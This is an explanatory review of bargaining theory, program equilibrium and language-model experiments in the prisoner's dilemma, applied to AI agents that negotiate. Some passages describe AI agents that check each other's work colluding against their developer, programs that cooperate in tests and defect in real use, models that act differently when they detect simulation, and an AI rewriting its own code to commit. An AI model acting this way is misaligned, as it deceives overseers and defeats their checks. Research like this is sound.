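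Fearon's first explanation is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A makes a final demand but doesn't know how costly war would be for B. A tough B would lose $10 by fighting, so war is worth $40 to it. A weak B would lose $40, so war is worth $10. A can safely demand $60, which either type would accept. If it demands $90 instead, only a weak B would accept, and A would get $30 from war with a tough B. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = $66. This is more than the safe $60, so A demands $90 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

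Asking B whether it is tough won't help, because a weak B would also say yes to get $40 instead of $10. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's leaders already expected some "blustering" from St. Petersburg.

Sometimes a side can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

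The second explanation is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal, even when neither has anything to hide. Suppose a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning the $100 from 50% to 75%. Attacking first is then worth $55 after the $20 cost of fighting, and no split can give both sides that much. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. If a surprise attack raised the chance only to 65%, it would be worth $45, less than the $50 each side gets from an even split, so both would keep to the deal.

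A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose $100 is at stake in each of five years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 50% this year and will be 90% from next year. If B attacks now, it expects half of $500 minus $20 in war costs, or $230. If B waits, war next year would be worth only $20 to it (10% of the remaining $400, minus the same costs), so A could offer it as little as that. Even if A gave B the whole $100 this year, B would end up with $120. B therefore attacks, although an even split every year would have given each side $250. A would be willing to promise that split, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

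Fearon finds his third explanation, indivisible stakes, less convincing. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but the winner could in principle compensate the loser, or the two could take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families. Fearon suspects that when states can't use such arrangements, domestic politics is usually the reason. Indivisibility should matter even less for software agents bargaining over money.

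### Two kinds of costly signal

A costly signal can sometimes reveal toughness when words alone can't. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later.

Suppose a challenger will seize a market unless it believes the defender will fight. The market is worth $100 to a tough defender and $30 to a weak one. War costs the defender $20 and gives it a 50% chance of keeping the market, so a tough defender would fight for an expected gain of $30 and a weak one would give up. If the defender visibly spends $31 on preparations, the challenger can infer that it is tough, because a weak defender would not spend more than the market is worth to it. The tough defender then keeps the market without a fight, but the preparations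 reduce its gain from $100 to $69.

When a signal works, a leader loses less by tying hands than by sinking costs, because the penalty for tied hands falls only on a leader who backs down. In Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, that penalty comes from the leader's own public and grows as the confrontation continues. In his 1997 models, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

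That result depends on keeping the two signals separate. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves a state's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive to it. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects together and found that bluffing becomes possible. An AI agent that buys computing power or stockpiles goods before a negotiation would also be both spending money and improving its position in a conflict, so an opponent couldn't treat the spending as proof of resolve.

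### Which of these devices AI agents have

Domestic audiences are the hardest to reproduce among AI agents. Fearon's audience costs require someone who acts on behalf of others, and an AI agent has an owner but no voters. The owner could replace an agent that backs down, but this is a penalty only if the agent's goals include staying in use. The owner would also often prefer a modest deal to a failed negotiation, and so may not punish backing down. A deposit that the agent forfeits to a third party if it backs down would be more convincing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) lists domestic audience costs among the conditions that experiments with language models could explore.

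Reputation could matter more for an AI agent than for a person. One model may conduct thousands of negotiations at once, and copies with the same instructions are likely to behave alike, so opponents who see one copy concede can expect the same from the rest. The owner therefore has a strong reason to want every copy to stand firm, but a copy that pursues only its current deal does not. An agent can also still escape a bad record by operating under a new name.

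Copying also makes bluffing harder, because anyone with access to the same model can rehearse a negotiation many times and see when it gives in. The owner can still keep the model's instructions and maximum price private, but the model's general willingness to back down would be difficult to hide.

Brinkmanship works only against a target that wants to avoid disaster. Whether an AI agent wants this depends on its goals, not on whether it can feel fear. If the target in the earlier example valued disaster at 0 instead of −90, it would concede only when the risk exceeded 60%. Such an agent would be hard to threaten, and its own threats of mutual ruin would be credible. Its owner would still suffer the full loss, so an owner who removes an agent's concern for disaster to make it a tougher bargainer takes a large risk. Experiments, including those with simulated nuclear crises, can test how much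 weight current models give to disaster.

Code could make commitment much easier. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and states have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. A program that rejects every offer below $16,000 could serve as one if the other side can check that this program is actually running and that its owner can't change it. Checking is harder with a language model, because reading its instructions doesn't show whether it will follow them under pressure. A simple program that blocks the model from accepting low offers would be easier to check. Agents that can read each other's code can also make their commitments conditional on that code.

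Software can also set the risk in a threat precisely. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that would start a war with a known probability each day until the opponent complied. He noted that the more automatic the box, the less reason the opponent has to test the threatener's nerve. A program could draw a random number and carry out a threat 7% of the time, while a president managing ships and aircraft can't control the risk that exactly. The threat works only if the target believes that nobody will switch the program off after an unlucky draw.

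An AI agent that bargains for an owner is a delegate, but the owner is usually easy to reach. A buyer's agent that says its limit is $16,000 may be able to ask for more authority within seconds, and the seller knows this. The limit becomes a commitment only if the owner gives up the power to change it during the talks. An owner can also use delegation as protection from threats, by choosing an agent that ignores them or one that has a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. Ignoring threats deters them only if potential threateners know beforehand that the agent will do so.

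### Commitment races

Easier commitment does not always help. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI agents might rush to bind themselves before they understand the consequences. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation arose. Such an agent threatens whenever it expects to gain, and gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse. When two of them play chicken, the first to commit gets 4 and the other gets 1, so each has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the other or thought carefully.

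Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on what each agent knows as well as on timing. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, neither adapts and they crash.

The same can happen to agents that mean only to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide, but A can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about $33 and B about $67. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, each will treat the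 other's idea of a fair share as bullying and punish it.

People rarely get into such extreme conflicts, but Kokotajlo doubts this is much comfort. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it, but an AI system might be able to by changing its own code. He also suggests that AI systems may worry less than people about gaining a reputation for giving in, for example because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit it. He holds these views tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is big.

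One objection is that an agent that reasons well would not reward whoever commits first. Suppose B always stands firm against a player that has locked its wheel to exploit it. If A can predict this, A expects −10 from locking its wheel and has no reason to do it. B's policy deters A, so B never has to crash. On this view, only agents that reason badly would race to commit first, because giving in to early commitments encourages others to make them.

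The objection is sound when A knows B's policy before A acts. If A has already locked its wheel, B gets 1 by yielding and −10 by refusing. An agent that judges each act by its consequences would yield, so B will refuse only if it has bound itself to a policy in advance. Refusing to be exploited is therefore also a commitment, and B must make it and reveal it before A acts. Kokotajlo replies to a similar objection that AI systems may face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose good commitments.

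Still, a race to adopt defensive policies is less dangerous than a race to make demands. Two agents that only refuse to be exploited can both yield in chicken and get 3 each. They conflict only if they disagree about what counts as exploitation, and even then they can limit the damage by refusing only some of the time. In the $100 example, A could accept B's demand for $67 just under 75% of the time. B would then average slightly less than the $50 that A considers fair, so it would gain nothing by demanding more. If B insisted anyway, they would still reach a deal almost three times in four. But A's policy can discourage the demand only if B knows about it and believes that A will follow it.

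## Theory of agents that can read or bind one another

People can seldom prove how they would respond to a demand, but the owner of a program can show its code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what becomes possible when both sides show theirs.

### Programs that check for a copy

In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

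For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round. Unlike a prisoner who breaks a promise, an owner who changes programs also changes the other program's move.

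Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against the harshest play by the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. The outcome can be as unfair as in repeated games. If both owners submit the same program, which defects half the time when it plays for A and always cooperates when it plays for B, A again averages 4 and B 1.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

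Exact matching can fail over trivial differences. Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation among AI systems, explains in episode 49 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026) that one extra space in either program makes both defect. So does a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate." Owners can agree on a text beforehand, but this is difficult if they write complex programs at different times. Looser checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

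### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses programs that reason about what the opponent will do, so differences in the wording of their code don't matter. One such program searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, so that the search always ends. No opponent can exploit this version if the program's proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with an opponent that will cooperate.

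It is less obvious what two of these programs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P exists, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. If the limit on proof length is large enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate.

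A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Surprisingly, the same reasoning shows that two copies of it will defect against each other. Let P now be the statement that both copies defect. A proof of P would make both defect, so P is again provable, and they do. They get 1 each, whereas two suspicious programs get 3 each. Critch and colleagues argue from reversals like this that people can't rely on intuition to predict how such programs will behave toward one another.

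Proof search can also be extremely slow. The simplest method, which Critch and colleagues use for illustration, tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. With a limit of ten characters, it can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect.

### Programs that simulate each other

Running the opponent's program is often easier than proving something about it. But if each program simulates the other, every simulation starts another one, and the process never ends.

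Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it, then copies the move the opponent makes in the simulation. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.1, there are nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on outwards, so both players cooperate.

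If ε is too large, an opponent can profit by defecting some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability q whenever it runs. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and with the standard payoffs the opponent averages

3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²

Cooperation earns 3. When q is small, the last term is negligible, so rare defection earns more than 3 unless ε ≤ 1/3, which is the condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Deterring an opponent that always defects requires only ε ≤ 1/2. At ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects earns less than 3, but one that defects one time in six averages about 3.02.

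These limits match the thresholds for tit-for-tat in the repeated game, δ ≥ 1/2 and δ ≥ 2/3, because another level of simulation follows with probability 1 − ε, just as another round follows with probability δ. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives ε ≤ 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

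In the same note, Oesterheld proves that programs that search for proofs also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents. The simulating program does whatever its opponent does, so the proof-searching program can treat it much like a copy of itself. Owners therefore don't have to agree on which of the two methods to use. A program that checks for an exact copy would defect against both.

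### Simulation with three or more players

Simulation may never end when each program has to simulate several others. With three players and ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, each of those starts another 1.8 on average, and the process has a one-in-nine chance of ending.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many imaginary rounds came before the current one, then simulates every player in those rounds. Each simulated program has fewer earlier rounds to simulate, so the process ends. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could limit it to.

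This is no longer true without shared randomness. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four. The other two programs can each respond by hiring a lawyer three times in four, but they draw their random numbers separately, so both hire one only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the fair share of 10. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no programs that learn about one another only through simulation can sustain the even split here. The full result still holds without shared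 randomness in games where each player's move adds fixed amounts to the players' payoffs or subtracts fixed amounts from them, whatever the others do.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents will often know something about each other without having full access to each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) extends the theory to this case and formalizes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The work also settled an open problem by proving that the suspicious program described above defects against the trusting one, which cooperates.

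Duclaux and colleagues model programs that each receive a set of probabilities for what the opponent's program might be. They prove that if each owner could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the owner wants, the outcomes of equilibria without random choices are the same as in the original game. The prisoner's dilemma then leads to mutual defection again. Testing a program as a black box has this weakness, because an owner could submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real interaction. Such tests are useful only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

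Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight simple programs. They defined transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent that deserved cooperation. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it under replicator dynamics. When programs required only 50% probability, the transparency threshold for full cooperation was 14% for information about behaviour and 7% for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

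Cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. Suppose a developer has two AI agents check each other's work, and each could gain by reporting the other. If both stay silent, they are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma and colluding against the developer. Greater transparency between the agents makes this collusion easier to sustain, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers should control what agents can learn about each other.

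The exact thresholds are weak evidence about real models, since they depend on eight very simple programs. The results of some match-ups also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Readable code can also help when agents can't agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation working to prevent conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

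An agent can adopt a surrogate goal to draw threats away. Suppose a criminal threatens to delete a company's database unless the company's AI agent pays $40,000. Losing the database would cost the company $100,000, and deleting it would cost the criminal $5,000. The agent pays 70% of the time.

Now suppose that, before any threat arrives, the company makes its agent care as much about a worthless file as about the database. Deleting the file would cost the criminal only $4,000. If the agent is just as likely to pay to protect the file, the criminal does better by threatening to delete it instead.

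| Chance that the agent pays | Target of the threat | Company's average loss | Criminal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Database | $58,000 | $26,500 |
| 70% | Worthless file | $28,000 | $26,800 |
| 30% | Database | $82,000 | $8,500 |
| 30% | Worthless file | $12,000 | $9,200 |

Both sides gain at either rate, so they don't need to agree on how often the agent should give in. The company does face a small drawback, because making threats becomes slightly more profitable.

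The criminal must also believe the goal is real. The company would like to announce the goal and then ignore threats against the file. If the criminal threatened a file the agent didn't care about, the agent would never pay and the criminal would lose $4,000 by deleting it. With an agent that pays 70% of the time, the criminal prefers to threaten the file only if at least 99% sure the goal is real. If deleting the file cost nothing, about 95% would be enough. The company can therefore make up for some doubt by choosing a goal against which threats are cheaper to carry out.

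Once failed threats are harmless, the company might want its agent to refuse more often. But if the agent paid only 30% of the time to protect the file and still paid 70% of the time to protect the database, the criminal would go back to threatening the database. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent must bargain as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the arrangement. The order of decisions may also matter, because an agent that already has the surrogate goal has something to lose when it refuses a threat, while an owner who fixes the agent's refusals beforehand may count on failed threats being harmless.

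Two sides could also agree to simulate a conflict and honour the result. In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over how to divide $100, and each loses $20 if bargaining fails and they fight. If they made the same demands but simulated the war instead of fighting it, each would save that $20. But they may disagree about which simulation to use, and a side that expects conflict to cost less may demand more.

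According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents with certain beliefs would each choose the same safe Pareto improvement. This improvement leaves neither agent worse off than if it had met all of the other's demands. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The Center wants to find out which of these assumptions are necessary.

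Its agenda also covers ways people or AI systems could rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out such arrangements, and to prepare for AI systems to take over some of the research.

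### Bargaining before the programs are fixed

Tennenholtz's players choose their programs once and at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes a longer process with two phases. The second phase begins when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They either reach a deal or lock in demands that can't both be met, in which case each carries out its fallback, such as walking away or fighting.

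The programs can be conditional. In one example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least 50% and fights if the two can't agree.

Agents make many of their strategic choices in the first phase. An agent can commit to part of a program and leave the rest open, for instance by promising never to accept less than 50%, or by handing later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to make commitments, and it can choose whether to learn what the other agent has committed to. If it visibly refuses to look, an early demand can't sway it, so the other agent has less reason to make one. But both agents may refuse to look and make incompatible demands.

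The model doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because during the first phase each may guess wrong about what the other will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to lower its demand if the two clashed, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to stay rigid, as in a commitment race. Program equilibrium shows which arrangements would be stable once in place, not whether agents would find them.

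DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information and commitments that others only partly believe. It includes only two agents, so neither has a reputation to protect with others, and it doesn't represent the choices of the agents' developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information or partial belief to change which remedies are most promising. That seems optimistic, because in the database example a doubt of just over 1% makes the surrogate goal fail. The model also assigns no payoffs or probabilities, so it can't predict how often bargaining would break down.

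### How readable real models are

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but publishing them would not make the model readable in the way these theories require. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that feeding one neural network's weights into another would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that the weights don't clearly describe behaviour. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

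Simulation is more promising because it only requires running the model. But a useful simulation would need the other side's model, its private instructions and the information it will have during the real negotiation. Few companies would give a competitor all of that. A model that could detect that it was in a simulation might also behave differently there, and undetectable changes of this kind bring back mutual defection.

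Two agents that run on the same model come closer to Tennenholtz's identical programs. But their owners will usually give them different instructions, so a shared model is only partial evidence of how the other agent will act.

Ordinary software fits the theory much better. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. A short public program that limits which offers a language model can accept would also fit. Lin and colleagues have language models write strategies as code and read their opponents' code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that prompts could serve as the programs and language models could run them, though a model may not follow its prompt reliably.

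## Experiments with language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, reports one of the first experiments of this kind. It tested GPT-4 and four other models in games of exactly ten rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with an opponent that always cooperated. But when an opponent defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds.

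This looks like grim trigger, but defecting also earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving at once, because this opponent never retaliated. GPT-4's choices in this game therefore don't show whether it was punishing the opponent or exploiting it. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the opponent would defect only once, it defected in every round, which suggests exploitation. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello took a more favourable view of older models.

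### The strategies of five models

A single game shows only how a model played against one opponent. Pal and colleagues estimated memory-one strategies for five models, which let them calculate how each model would do against opponents it had never played. The table shows how many of the 50 answers in each situation were cooperative.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest named strategy |
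|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift, with some randomness |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | Nearly all | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after the opponent has defected against it, then cooperates in the next round whatever the opponent does. The models differed most in what they did after exploiting the other player. Claude and Llama returned to cooperation, GPT-4o and Gemini kept defecting, and GPT-5 split almost evenly between the two.

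If the game never ends, all five strategies are partner strategies. If it has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still Nash equilibria. Claude's strategy fails, as win-stay, lose-shift does, because one round of punishment is slightly too weak. A constant defector playing against it alternates between 5 points and 1 point and earns about 301 points in an average game, while steady cooperation earns 300. The margin is so small that failing this test is weak evidence of how well the strategy would do in practice.

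But if the chance of ending is 50%, always defecting against Forgiver earns about 7.3 points, while cooperating earns only 6. A sensible player would punish more harshly or stop cooperating.

### Changing the length, payoffs and wording

Pal and colleagues told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, and tried four values from 1% to 50%. Claude used Forgiver and Llama used grim trigger at every value. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after mutual defection and after exploiting its opponent.

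Both changes are in the direction that theory predicts, but neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of these values. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all of them, even though it did not vary with the chance of the game ending. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium until that chance passes 50%, the highest value in the experiment. A model can therefore play an equilibrium strategy without adjusting for how long the game is likely to last.

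The researchers also varied the temptation to defect. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 10 points, but a player gained x extra points by defecting, whatever the other player did. Most of the models' strategies stopped being partner strategies once x passed 5. For strategies that punish for one round, this is because a defector gets 10 + x and then x, which is more than the 20 points from two rounds of cooperation if x is above 5. GPT-4o avoided the problem by moving from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger as x increased. GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, while Claude kept using Forgiver until x reached 10, when mutual cooperation was worth no more than mutual defection.

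In a separate test, the models played ten-round games against one another. All of them cooperated in every round when told that the game would last at least ten rounds. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and finished with 32 points to its opponents' 27. The other four models never defected, although doing so in the last round would have earned them more points.

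None of the models defected before round ten, although backward induction implies that they should have. But GPT-5 would have gained nothing by defecting earlier against the other four. If it had defected in round nine and the opponent had retaliated in round ten, it would have finished with 30 points instead of 32.

Adding a sentence to the prompt often had a larger effect than changing the rules. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect constantly, though GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in their opening moves. "Be a saint" made four of them always cooperate. Like the instruction to outscore the other agent, these sentences change the model's goal.

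Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt led Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to defect almost constantly. This effect is harder to explain, because the original prompt already said that a model's final reward was its total points. Near-constant defection is a poor way to maximise points against an opponent that reciprocates, so the added sentence seems to have made the models more competitive without making them better at earning points.

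Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five models' strategies would perform against each other in tournaments, using 15 versions of the experiment. Claude came first in 12. Its mild punishment of defection worked well against models that rarely defected first, but a strategy that persistently exploited others would have been a harder test.

Fixed rules let researchers trace a change in behaviour to one sentence or number. The rules also remove many choices an agent would face in real dealings. The models couldn't leave a bad partner, propose different terms or hide a move, and they had no owner who might want something other than the stated points. Textbooks discuss the game at length, so the models may also have been repeating familiar advice, although neutral labels make the game harder to recognise.

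Some prompts ask a model to play as a human rather than as itself. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tells each model that it is "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". Cooperation in such games may reflect what a model has learned about people.

### Differences between developers and versions

In the largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Success in coordination games varied much less, from 62% to 85%.

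The range for cooperation is hard to interpret because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, against themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, and only once against each.

How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 71% of rounds if its opponents cooperated three-quarters of the time, but in only 49% if they cooperated half the time. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models scored 39% to 40% against the other set of opponents, so some of the gap between them and Opus may come from the opponents. GPT-5 Nano also scored low,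 but it would have done so against any opponent, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

Comparisons within the group of sixteen are more reliable. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for version 2.5 and 56.8% for version 3. A company that upgrades its agent to the next version could therefore find that it negotiates very differently with suppliers.

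Models also differed at the end of the game. In round ten, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. However, experiments have produced conflicting results on how these model families play a known last round.

Results for a single model can conflict too. In Pal's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. The two experiments used different prompts, and Affonso pooled all ten cooperation games, including the El Farol bar problem, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if few others go. Doing the opposite of what others do can be sensible in that game, so the pooled figures may make Llama's play in the prisoner's dilemma look stranger than it was.

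### Stakes and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change a game's equilibria. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' behavior also stays the same. Five models each played against themselves in 10,000 ten-round games, with prompts in five languages and payoffs multiplied by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation. Before scaling, each player received a penalty of 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10 points.

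| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary numbers. The other models changed less and not always in the same direction, and the largest changes came at the small scales. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with older models, also found that GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected less. Comparing two models with a single payoff table can therefore be misleading, because a different choice of units might change which one cooperates more.

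Han and colleagues also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

One possible reason is that the models sometimes treated the penalties as rewards. The same numbers would then still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. The move the researchers counted as cooperation would earn more whatever the opponent did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish player who made this mistake would appear to be cooperating.

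Huynh and colleagues, who used the same numbers, suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made this mistake in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. The Arabic and Chinese prompts that Han's team reused from an earlier project could also lead models to make it, because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the way models process small decimals, but it isn't possible to tell from their data which is right.

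Results also depended on the language of the prompt. For every model, changing the scale had about twice as much effect in some languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model. Because the Arabic and Chinese prompts were flawed, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from language itself. Still, the differences are a reason to test an agent in every language it will negotiate in.

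### Longer memory

A player needs some memory to reciprocate, but a longer record of past rounds can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. Across four games, a longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

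In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round whether they saw 2 past rounds or 80. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% to 85%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 92% to 21%. Declines were more common in the other games, such as a trust game in which a player risks points by giving them to someone who may not return any.

Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation fell because the models struggled with long prompts or because of what the prompts contained. In the trust game, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which suggests that the content mattered more than the length. A defection drops out of a two-round record after two rounds but stays in an 80-round record for much longer, along with any retaliation that follows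 it.

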